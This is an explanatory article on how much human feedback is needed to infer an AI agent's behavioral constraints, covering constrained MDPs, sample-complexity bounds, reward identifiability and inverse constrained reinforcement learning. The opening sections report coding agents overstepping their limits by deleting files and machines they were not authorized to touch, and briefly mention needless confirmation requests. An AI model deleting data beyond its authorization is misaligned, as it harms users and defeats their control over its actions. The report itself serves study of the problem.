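# How much human feedback is needed to pin down a behavioral constraint

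## Constraints, feedback and what counts as enough

A behavioral constraint is a limit on what an agent may do, whatever its goal. Examples include a speed limit and a rule that a software agent may delete a file only with permission. People can often recognize a violation of a constraint but cannot write the constraint out in full. Researchers therefore build systems that infer constraints from human feedback, for instance by recording what people do or by asking them whether a given action broke the rule. How much feedback this takes is partly a mathematical question, and it has fairly definite answers once the kind of feedback and the meaning of "pinning down" are specified.

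Suppose an agent has met three cases of the deletion rule. The user told it to delete a draft, and it did. It deleted the user's notes without being asked, and the user objected. It deleted a temporary file it had created a minute earlier, and the user did not mind. At least three rules fit these cases: the agent may delete the files a user names and its own temporary files, it may delete anything it created, or it may delete anything the user did not write. These rules differ on whether the agent may delete a report that it wrote last week and the user has since edited. They also give little help with the request "clean the folder", which names no file. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists that phrase among simple instructions that can lead to data loss.

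Real agents get this boundary wrong. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 50 of them, the agent did more than the user had asked for. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of a project's code. In 38 reports, though, the agent ignored an instruction it had been given, and better knowledge of the rule would not have helped.

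OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorized the model to delete remote machines 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find them and ran its cleanup on machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. OpenAI attributes such behavior partly to a tendency to treat every action as allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited it. In OpenAI's test for going beyond the authorized target, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards did so 48% of the time, while the later GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent can also err by asking too much, and OpenAI tests for needless requests for confirmation too. It warns in its guide for developers that GPT-6 Astra may now stop to ask when the user expected it to continue.

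### A constraint as a cost, and as a set of policies

The usual model of an agent making a series of choices is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action.

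Suppose an agent has one file that looks like clutter, and deleting it earns a reward of 1. The agent can delete the file at once or spend a step asking first, and users say yes 80% of the time. With γ = 0.9, asking first and deleting only after a yes earns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on average, so an agent that maximizes reward alone will never ask.

A constrained MDP adds a cost whose expected discounted total must not exceed a threshold. Suppose each deletion without permission costs 1 and everything else costs nothing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint hard when the threshold equals the lowest possible cost, usually zero, and soft when the threshold is higher. With a threshold of zero, the agent in the example has to ask, and its expected reward is 0.72. With a threshold of 0.05, it may delete without asking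 one time in twenty, which raises its expected reward to 0.734. A soft constraint limits only the average, so it allows a few very bad runs if the others are clean. This is reasonable for a fuel budget, but much less so when a bad run could delete someone's only copy of a thesis.

Both totals depend on the policy through its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

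μ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ]

The policy that asks first has an occupancy of 1 on "ask" and 0.72 on "delete with permission". To get the total reward, multiply each occupancy by the reward for that state and action and add up; the total cost works the same way with costs. (Some authors multiply μ by 1 − γ, so that an endless run sums to 1.)

One can also describe a constraint by the policies it permits instead of by a cost function. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this and calls the permitted policies the safe set. The safe set is convex because total cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so a mixture of two permitted policies has a cost between theirs and is also permitted.

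Different combinations of cost function and threshold can define the same set of safe policies. For example, doubling both the cost and the threshold leaves the safe set unchanged. A more troublesome case involves a shared drive that the agent cannot reach. A cost function that penalizes deletions on that drive permits exactly the same policies as one that ignores them. If someone later connects the drive, the two functions will no longer permit the same policies.

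### Four kinds of feedback and their price

A person can demonstrate the task, for example by tidying the folder while the system records. She can compare two runs and pick the better one. She can correct a run, for example by striking one file off the agent's deletion list. Or she can give a direct label by saying yes or no when asked whether a particular deletion broke the rule. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines demonstrations, comparisons and corrections in much this way, and treats the yes-or-no label as the simplest form of a rating.

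*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons, demonstrations and corrections as choices from a set of options. If the person chooses without error, her choice rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better. In the paper's example, a robot has to get past a rug to a goal, and the unknown reward depends on staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. If the person prefers a path around the rug to one over it, her choice rules out rewards that favor walking on the rug. It leaves the value of the goal open, because both paths end there. A demonstration rules out more, because the person chose it over every other path, including those that never reach the goal. A correction to a path that already ends at the goal gives information about the rug and the dirt but not about the goal.

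The richer evidence from a demonstration depends on options that nobody displayed, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may be wrong about what those options were. If the person never noticed that she could cross the rug, her detour is no evidence that she dislikes it.

The time needed to give one unit of feedback depends heavily on the task. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one, so a demonstration takes about as long as 3.7 reviews. According to *GDPval* (2025), experts took more than an hour on average for each comparison. Feedback on short clips of behavior takes far less time. The 20 participants in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 pairwise preferences a minute.

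That last result conflicts with a common assumption, reported by Metz and colleagues, that people find comparisons easier than absolute scores. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) timed eight raters at roughly ten seconds a judgment and found no significant time advantage for comparisons either. Both studies are small, and a comparison requires looking at two things. Timings for corrections are scarcer. In *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (2026), people correcting food records spent a mean of 318 seconds by hand and 251 seconds with AI help. These times are only a rough guide to other work.

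A permission prompt is a direct label that the agent requests while it works. Each one takes little time to answer, but the time adds up. Fortune (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code can require it to ask before certain actions, and that some coders let it decide more on its own, partly to save time. Zhong and colleagues call the next stage approval fatigue, when users approve everything without reading it or switch the prompts off. Users may therefore stop giving these ten-second labels carefully after the first few hundred.

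### Two questions and three goals

Someone who tidies folders for years without ever deleting a log file may be following a rule, or may see nothing to gain by deleting one. More recordings of their work would give a sharper estimate of what they do but would never settle which explanation is right, while asking them directly might settle it in seconds. Liu and colleagues note that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, and that methods for inferring constraints usually get around this by assuming the reward is known.

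A reward or constraint is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. Sample complexity is the number of observations sufficient, or necessary, to estimate it within a stated error with a stated probability. It helps to establish identifiability first, because a count of demonstrations means little if no number of them could identify the true reward or constraint.

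Both answers also depend on the goal. One goal is to recover the constraint itself, meaning the cost function and its threshold. A more modest goal is to behave well in the setting where the feedback came from, which doesn't require the learner to know why the log files are kept. The most demanding goal is to behave well in a new setting, where the tasks differ or the same actions have different consequences.

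Copying the demonstrator may be enough in the original setting, but Liu and colleagues note that one wrong prediction can take the copy off the demonstrated path and lead to a series of others, and that a copied policy is particularly hard to transfer to an environment with different dynamics. Lindner and colleagues' method can handle new tasks without recovering the true costs. Since mixtures of safe policies are safe, an agent with a new task can search among mixtures of the demonstrated policies, and its safety is guaranteed as long as the dynamics stay the same.

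Changed dynamics are harder to handle. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if the learner considers every possible reward function, the reward it infers from demonstrations is not guaranteed to transfer even to slightly different transition probabilities when the constraints may also change. A suitable restriction on the reward functions it considers solves this. The shared drive is a simple example of the problem, because the feedback gave no reason to prefer one cost function over the other, and the difference between them matters in the new setting.

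### How many labels are enough

Direct labels give the simplest bound on sample complexity. Suppose the true rule permits a deletion only when every condition on some list holds. The list could include any of twenty conditions, such as "the user named the file", "a backup exists" and "no other program has the file open". Each condition is either on the list or off it, so there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) candidate rules. Cases arrive at random from the agent's ordinary work, a person labels each one correctly, and the learner picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels.

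The learner cannot be guaranteed to find the exact rule. According to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, several rules may fit the examples until the learner has seen every possible case, and a random sample may be unrepresentative. The guarantee therefore has two tolerances. The error ε is the share of future cases that the chosen rule may get wrong, and the failure probability δ is the chance that an unrepresentative sample leads to a rule whose error exceeds ε. This is why the framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is called "probably approximately correct".

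Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, prove that for a finite set H of candidate rules this many labels suffice:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

In this proof, a rule is bad if it gives the wrong verdict on more than a share ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random label with probability at most 1 − ε, and with m independent labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one agrees with all m labels is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

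For 2²⁰ rules, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the logarithms are 13.86 and 3.00, and the bound is about 1,690 labels. If each label took ten seconds, one person could finish in under five hours. If each took 109 minutes, as a GDPval review does, the work would take about 3,070 hours, or a year and a half full-time.

The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. Doubling the candidates adds only 69 labels, and squaring their number, to 2⁴⁰, brings the total to about 3,070. Halving ε, by contrast, doubles the number of labels. The ln|H| term accounts for choosing a rule after seeing the labels. A single rule fixed beforehand could be checked with 300 labels, but Schapire and Mittal show that the argument for dropping the term in general is wrong, because the chosen rule depends on the sample.

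This guarantees good verdicts in the same setting, but not recovery of the rule itself. If every file the agent meets has a backup, no label can show whether "a backup exists" is on the list.

The bound also assumes that the true rule is among the candidates. If the real condition is something like "the user would not miss it", and none of the twenty captures that, the learner may find no rule that fits. It can still choose the candidate with the fewest mistakes on the labeled cases. For that situation, the notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give a bound with 2ε² in place of ε, which raises the example to about 84,300 labels. This bound guarantees only that the rule's true error is at most ε above its error on the labeled cases. Adding candidates makes it more likely that one of them is right, and it requires few extra labels because the bound grows only with the logarithm of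 the number of candidates. Lecture notes from the University of Washington express the same idea as a bound that grows with the number of bits needed to write the rule down, which is twenty in this example.

A version of the bound can handle some infinite sets of candidates by counting the ways they can classify the observed data. For example, there are infinitely many possible speed caps, but they can sort m distinct observed speeds into "allowed" and "too fast" in only m + 1 ways.

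The labels must also be correct. The learner discards every candidate that disagrees with any label, so one wrong label makes it discard the true rule. This requirement is hard to meet. *GDPval* reports that experts comparing the same work agreed 71% of the time. Wrong labels also increase the number of labels needed.

Finally, future cases must come from the same distribution as the labeled ones. The error ε is the share of those cases the rule gets wrong, and it doesn't measure how much harm a mistake does. Suppose one deletion in a thousand would wipe out a project. A rule that is wrong about every such deletion and right about everything else has an error of 0.1%, well within the 1% tolerance. The same rule could do great damage in a job where such deletions are common. Reducing ε to 0.001 takes about 16,900 random labels, nearly all of them for ordinary files, which is a good reason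 to let the learner choose some of its questions.

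## Which rewards human feedback cannot tell apart

Some pairs of reward functions predict the same answers to every question of a given kind, so a learner can't tell them apart with such questions even if it chooses which ones to ask. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies these pairs for the most common kinds of feedback. Its results matter for constraints too, because a reward can include a penalty for breaking a rule.

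Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that takes the true reward R and returns the data a learner would have in the unlimited-data limit. For demonstrations, f(R) is the demonstrator's policy. For comparisons, it is how often the person prefers one run to the other, for each pair of runs. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the learner cannot tell R₁ from R₂. They group together all rewards that yield the same data and call the resulting grouping the invariance partition of f. Unlimited data identifies the group that contains the true reward, but gives no evidence about which member it is.

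A use of the learned reward is also a function, g, such as the one that takes a reward and returns its optimal policies. The use is safe when it tolerates the grouping:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The same condition ranks data sources by ambiguity. If it holds for two sources f and g, then f is no more ambiguous than g. Some pairs can't be ranked, because each source can distinguish rewards that the other cannot. Anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data itself. For example, a Q-function gives the expected return from taking an action and then following a given policy. If two rewards have the same optimal Q-function, no policy computed from that function can distinguish them.

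### Moving credit between steps

The best-known ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the state, with Φ = 0 where the task ends, and define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In a two-step task with γ = 0.9, an agent asks for permission, always gets it, and then deletes a file. Asking earns 0 and deleting earns 1, so the return from the start is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Now suppose the state between permission and deletion has a potential of 1 and the other states have a potential of 0. Asking then earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and deleting earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0. The return from the start is still 0.9.

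Under the original reward, permission is only a means to deleting the file, while the new one rewards getting permission and gives nothing for the deletion. In a longer task, the potential added at one step cancels against the potential subtracted at the next, so the return from a state s changes by −Φ(s) whatever the agent does. Potential shaping therefore preserves optimal policies in every environment, but it can badly mislead anyone who reads the learned reward as a list of what the person cares about.

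### What demonstrations leave open

If the demonstrator always acts optimally and sometimes takes each of the equally good actions, the learner can infer only which actions are best in each state, even from the whole policy. When the demonstrator always asks before deleting, for example, the learner can't tell whether deleting without asking is worse by 0.01 or by 1,000. An agent that maximizes the learned reward perfectly will behave well in either case. Training often falls short of the optimum, though, and an agent that will make some mistakes needs a reward that ranks the worse ones lower. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just which ones are optimal.

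Demonstrations constrain the reward even less in states the demonstrator never visits, where it can take almost any values that don't make leaving the demonstrated path attractive. If the demonstrator may also skip some equally good actions, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior.

Many methods for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from behavior, assume that the demonstrator makes mistakes in a particular way. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks an action with probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. If such a demonstrator asks first 99% of the time and deletes without asking 1% of the time, deleting without asking is worse by ln(99)/β, or about 4.6/β. We can therefore infer how much worse a mistake is from how often it happens, which we can't do with a perfect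 demonstrator. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping still can't be told apart.

Economists have studied the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields independently arrived at closely related models with the same choice probabilities. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the ambiguity arises because the policy depends only on differences between actions in the same state, so adding the same amount to all of them has no effect. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces.

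A common remedy is to normalize the reward, such as by fixing the reward of one action at zero. This selects one reward from the group, but only by convention. In the two-step task, one convention would select the reward for deleting and another the reward for asking, though the demonstrations support both equally.

The reward is also ambiguous when it depends on what happens after the action. Suppose emptying the trash destroys a file the user needed 10% of the time. The user's reward is 1 if nothing is lost and −19 if a file is lost, which averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1. A flat reward of −1 for emptying the trash has the same average, as does a perverse reward of −2 if nothing is lost and +8 if a file is. All three lead to the same behavior because the demonstrator chooses before knowing the outcome. Skalse and colleagues call a change in reward that preserves this average S′-redistribution,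 where S′ is the next state.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons can settle that last question, because the person sees the outcomes, or at least the ones that are visible to them. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring run 1 to run 2 depends on the difference in their returns, G₁ − G₂:

P(prefer 1 to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

Suppose first that the person may compare fragments of any length, including a single step against a fragment with no steps at all, which has a return of zero. If p is how often the person prefers the step to nothing, then

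R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) · ln(p / (1 − p))

This determines the reward of every step that can occur. With β = 1, the person prefers asking for permission over nothing 50% of the time if asking is worth 0, and 71% of the time if it is worth 0.9. These comparisons separate the two rewards in the two-step task, which demonstrations could not do. Only the rewards of impossible steps remain undetermined, such as deletions on the disconnected shared drive. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends on allowing such flexible comparisons. It isn't obvious how a person would judge whether one request for permission is better than nothing.

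Noisy comparisons of whole runs, starting from the beginning of the task, leave more rewards indistinguishable. Both rewards in the two-step task give a return of 0.9, so the person has no reason to answer differently under one than under the other. In general, the learner cannot detect potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, or changes to the reward for steps that no run reaches. Knowing the exact return of every run would determine only one additional constant. None of these undetected changes affects optimal behavior in the original environment. Comparisons of whole runs can distinguish the three rewards for emptying the trash, because some of the runs end with a lost file.

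A person who never makes a mistake gives the learner less information. The learner gets only a ranking, such as "trash emptied, nothing lost" over "trash left alone" over "file lost". The rewards 1, 0 and −19 fit this ranking, and so do 1, 0 and −1. If emptying the trash has a 10% chance of losing a file, it is worth −1 on average under the first set, so the agent should leave the trash alone. Under the second set it is worth 0.8, so the agent should empty it. Such noiseless comparisons can therefore fail to identify optimal behavior even in the original environment, which is unusual among the data sources Skalse and colleagues studied.

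How much a noiseless ordering reveals about the rewards depends on the environment. If one action earns 1 and another earns 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor, the person is indifferent between taking the first action twice and the second once. This tie determines the ratio of the two rewards. In an environment without such ties, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero may be undetectable. Skalse and colleagues only partly characterize this ambiguity for whole runs.

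If the user answers without error, the learner can find out how much better one outcome is than another by asking about gambles, such as whether the user would accept a 10% chance of losing a file to have the trash emptied. The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem implies that a complete set of such preferences determines the returns up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, which is enough to find an optimal policy.

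### Reading sizes from error rates

Noisy comparisons also contain information about how much better one run is than another, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. With β = 1, a person prefers the better run 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

The signal becomes useless for large differences, though. Someone comparing an outcome worth 1 with an outcome worth −19 would make a mistake about once in 485 million comparisons, which is too rare to measure. The learner would instead have to use comparisons between a series of intermediate outcomes, each slightly worse than the one before. So the severe harms that a constraint should prevent are the hardest to measure this way, even if the noise model is exactly right.

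If the learner assumes the wrong model of how people choose, it may infer sizes for reward differences that the data don't support. Suppose a person makes mistakes 10% of the time no matter how much is at stake. A learner that assumes the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 will infer a reward difference of ln(9), or about 2.2, for every pair. Comparisons among three options could reveal the error. If A's reward is 2.2 higher than B's, and B's is 2.2 higher than C's, then A's should be 4.4 higher than C's. The model then predicts that the person will choose A over C almost 99% of the time, but they do so only 90% of the time.

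Uneven attention is harder to detect. Suppose a person compares documents carefully (β = 2) and photos carelessly (β = 0.5), and the better option in each pair has a reward exactly 1 higher. The person picks the better document 88% of the time and the better photo 62% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both infers reward differences of 2 for documents and 0.5 for photos, and concludes that documents matter four times as much. This error can be detected only if someone also compares documents with photos.

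*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses this problem by letting the assumed rationality, β, vary with the context and the responses, whereas some earlier methods fitted a single β. An unknown but constant β is a much smaller problem, because it leaves only the unit of reward undetermined.

### Combining sources and changing the environment

If each of two sources separates some rewards that the other cannot, using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. Skalse and colleagues give the example of Q-values, which rule out potential shaping but not S′-redistribution, and the returns of whole runs, which rule out S′-redistribution but leave some potential shaping.

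Within one environment, most common sources of feedback leave similar sets of rewards indistinguishable. With unlimited data and correct noise models, noisy comparisons of whole runs reveal everything about the reward that noisy demonstrations could, so adding demonstrations would not help. This is consistent with the rug example from Jeon and colleagues, in which one demonstration ruled out more rewards than one comparison did, because a single demonstration can be more informative than a single comparison even if comparisons reveal more with unlimited data.

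The three rewards for emptying the trash all fitted the demonstrations perfectly, but they can differ when the environment changes. Suppose the agent moves to a computer where emptying the trash destroys a needed file 50% of the time. The user's true reward now averages −9, while the flat reward still gives −1 and the perverse one gives +3. An agent that learned the perverse reward should therefore empty the trash at every opportunity.

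Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. For any number L, some reward function makes L the average reward of emptying the trash on the new computer and still agrees with everything the learner saw on the old one. If x is the reward when nothing is lost and y is the reward when a file is lost, the old data require 0.9x + 0.1y = −1, and the choice of L requires 0.5x + 0.5y = L. Such a pair of equations has a solution whenever the two probability distributions differ. The same holds for every action in every state where the transition probabilities have changed, so the learned reward is unconstrained there.

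The theorem covers any data that can be computed from a Q-function, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrations. It doesn't cover noisy comparisons of runs, because these distinguish between rewards with different outcomes. A reward learned from such comparisons can still fail to transfer if the new environment leads to states that the old one never reached.

The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, emptying the trash has the same reward whatever happens, so there is nothing to redistribute among outcomes. Many researchers assume rewards of this kind, often for convenience, but the assumption would be false for this user, who cares whether a file was lost. A designer can make the assumption true by making "file lost" a state with its own reward, but the learner then needs data about that state,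 which it may not have.

Observing the user in several environments can also resolve the ambiguity. If the learner knows β and knows that leaving the trash alone is worth 0, noisy demonstrations on both computers give averages of −1 and −9. The two equations have a single solution, x = 1 and y = −19. A binding constraint would reintroduce some ambiguity, this time between the reward and the constraint.

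### Preferences or planning errors

All these results assume that the learner knows how the person turns preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person as a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the policy π = p(R).

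Without assumptions about the planner p, the person's behavior rules out no reward, because some planner produces π whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more environments, which helped in the trash example, may not help here. The possible harm is also large, because whatever the agent does, some reward fits the person's behavior and makes the agent's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

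A preference for simple explanations is not enough to identify a person's reward from their behavior. Suppose a user always asks colleagues before deleting shared files. The natural explanation is that the user cares about the colleagues' work and plans reasonably well, with some lapses. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other explanations. The user may follow a fixed routine without having any preferences, may get a reward for each action the routine prescribes, or may dislike each of those actions and always choose the worst option available.

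Simplicity here means the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, and these three need only a few lines of code beyond that, so they are among the simplest possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the natural explanation gives the same behavior with the opposite preferences, and the program is nearly the same length. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short.

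Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity favors the wrong answer also requires the natural explanation to be longer than the odd ones, which they only conjecture. They argue that a full account of someone's biases would have to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation, and that people disagree about what counts as rational.

This is the weakest part of the argument, because a long explanation may still be part of the shortest program for the behavior. If people do act by pursuing goals with imperfect planning, the shortest program might compute those goals and that planning. A similar argument would suggest that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the initial state of the universe, which most physicists would find surprising.

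The comparison with physics is limited because one can predict a person's behavior perfectly without dividing it into preferences and mistakes, but can't help them get what they want without that division. The blog post *preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly argues that we attribute preferences in this setting to satisfy them, not to predict people better. We therefore can't use predictive success to choose between explanations that predict the same behavior. The result about reversed preferences also doesn't depend on the conjecture. At best, simplicity slightly favors either the original preferences or their reverse, and the proof doesn't establish which.

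The learner therefore needs an assumption that it cannot learn from the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and note that people must share some of them, since they often agree about each other's motives. Even a weak one can help. For example, assuming that people seldom choose the worst available option on purpose would rule out the reversed explanation, though not the fixed routine.

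Another approach is to study the planner in tasks where the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes work that estimates people's noise levels in such tasks, and a study that judges drivers' skill by assuming they don't want to hit obstacles. This works if people plan in much the same way when the reward is unknown. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that knowing someone's planner and policy would reveal their preferences. The results of Skalse and colleagues imply that even this knowledge would often reveal only a group of possible rewards.

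### Models of the person that are nearly right

Any practical model of a person will be wrong somewhere, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. In the experiments they review, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong models can cause large errors in the reward, and that these errors shrink as the models improve. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that a wrong assumption about which options the person had is catastrophic in some cases. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the person's planner from data instead of assuming one, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

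Even a correct model of the person may not be enough to identify their reward. Standard models discount a reward t steps away by γᵗ, but behavioral research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

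People handle this conflict differently. One person sticks to the original plan and exercises. Another joins but goes home instead of exercising, and a third expects to do the same and so never joins. A learner needs a correct model of how the person handles the conflict.

Even if it does know, and also knows the discounting exactly, it may be unable to find the policy that would be optimal with ordinary discounting. In the two-step task, a reward one step away counts for half to a person with k = 1, so rewards of 0 then 1 and rewards of 0.5 then 0 both make the task worth 0.5 from the start. If the person could take 0.7 immediately instead, they would tend to take it, equally often in either case. But for an agent that plans with γ = 0.9, rewards of 0 then 1 make the task worth 0.9, and rewards of 0.5 then 0 make it worth 0.5. The agent should do the task in the first case and take the 0.7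 in the second, and it can't tell from the person's behavior which case it is in.

Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in almost any task of limited length, unless the person and the agent discount the first step of delay equally. An assistant that should plan more patiently than its user therefore needs other evidence of what the user wants.

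## What demonstrations reveal about a constraint

A learner that knows the reward can often tell whether a user who never deletes log files is following a rule or has nothing to gain from deleting them. If the user wants to free space, and deleting the logs would free more than anything the user does delete, the user is probably following a rule. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) uses the same reasoning to learn constraints from demonstrations. If an available path earns more reward than the one the expert took, it infers that something on that path is forbidden.

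*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a cartoon of two bridges. The agent gets more reward the faster it reaches the goal, and the lower bridge is quicker. In the real world a lion sits on the lower bridge, so the expert takes the upper one. A learner whose simulator has no lion can still infer from the expert's detour that it should avoid the lower bridge, though not why.

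In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) use demonstrated paths to infer which cells of a grid are unsafe. Every cell on a demonstrated path is safe, and every path with a higher reward contains at least one unsafe cell. If a higher-reward path has five cells and the demonstrations cross four of them, the fifth is unsafe. If they cross only three, at least one of the other two is unsafe, but the data don't show which.

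The inference goes wrong if the expert overlooked the better path, as in the rug example, or if the learner is mistaken about the reward.

### The fewest rules that explain the behavior

Many sets of rules usually fit the same demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how probable they make the behavior. The learner starts with a model of the environment that has the right reward but lacks some constraints. It assumes that the expert is slightly noisy and chooses each permitted run ξ with probability proportional to exp(βR(ξ)), where R(ξ) is the run's total reward. For N demonstrations that all obey a set of constraints C,

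P(demonstrations | C) = Πᵢ exp(βR(ξᵢ)) / Z(C)ᴺ

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR(ξ)) over all runs that C permits. If any demonstration breaks C, the probability is zero. The numerator doesn't depend on C, so the most likely constraints are those that rule out as much of the expected behavior as possible without ruling out any demonstration.

Suppose a user who needs space can clear a cache (reward 1), delete old drafts (2), delete logs (3) or delete font files (−3). With β = 1 and no rules, the user would delete logs 66% of the time. If ten demonstrations show only caches and drafts being deleted, those demonstrations are about 55,000 times as likely under a rule against deleting logs as under no rules. Adding a rule against deleting fonts makes them only 5% more likely, because the user would hardly ever have deleted fonts anyway.

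Even this 5% improvement is a problem for the method, because a learner free to choose any constraints will forbid everything it has not seen, as Scobee and Sastry point out. One remedy is to consider only a library of plausible rules. Another is to subtract a penalty for each added constraint, as Liu and colleagues do in their objective. Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, always choosing the one that rules out the most remaining behavior. They stop when the next constraint brings the predicted behavior too little closer to the demonstrations, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

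The stopping threshold limits which rules the learner can find. A rule that excludes a share p of the runs the learner still expects reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p), however many demonstrations there are. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry chose, the learner never adopts a rule that excludes less than about 9.5% of those runs. In the example, it would adopt the rule about logs, which reduces the divergence by 1.09, but never the rule about fonts, which reduces it by 0.005.

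Their own test shows the same effect. They drew 100 demonstrations from a 9-by-9 grid in which the agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The method found constraints on cells, actions and terrain features, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would almost never make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

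Scobee and Sastry also applied the method to recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, after learning the reward from walks without the obstacle. The method detected an obstacle in the middle but also marked three free cells as blocked. A lower threshold might have filled in the rest of the obstacle, at the risk of more false alarms. The method also needs demonstrations without violations, because the learner treats a cell as permitted if even one person steps on it.

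Checking states and actions one by one is impractical when they are continuous. Anwar and colleagues instead use a neural network that scores each state-action pair from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). They alternate between training an agent to maximize its reward under the current scores and updating the scores, raising them where the expert goes and lowering them where only the agent goes. A penalty on low scores keeps the preference for few constraints. The method doesn't require a known model of the environment's dynamics, although the theory behind it assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the constraints are hard.

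The experiments used simulated robots that could run backwards more easily than forwards, with a ban on going more than three units behind the starting line. The trained agents performed about as well as the experts. The constraint learned from a four-legged robot also worked for the same robot with two legs disabled and for a simple robot with a different task. A rival method did equally well on the original robots, but its constraint failed on the new ones. Agents trained under it broke no rules but earned less reward than agents that ignored the constraint altogether, apparently because the learned constraint forbade too much. So a preference for few constraints may matter more in a new setting than in the original one.

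### Prohibitions that leave no trace

The robots in that experiment had an incentive to run backwards, which made the ban easy to detect. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) describes what a learner can infer in general if it knows the reward, the dynamics and the expert's policy exactly. The paper calls a cost function feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it, and keeps only the minimal feasible costs, which penalize as few actions as possible.

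For each action in each state, their result compares the total reward and total cost of taking the action once and then following the expert, both measured relative to following the expert from the start.

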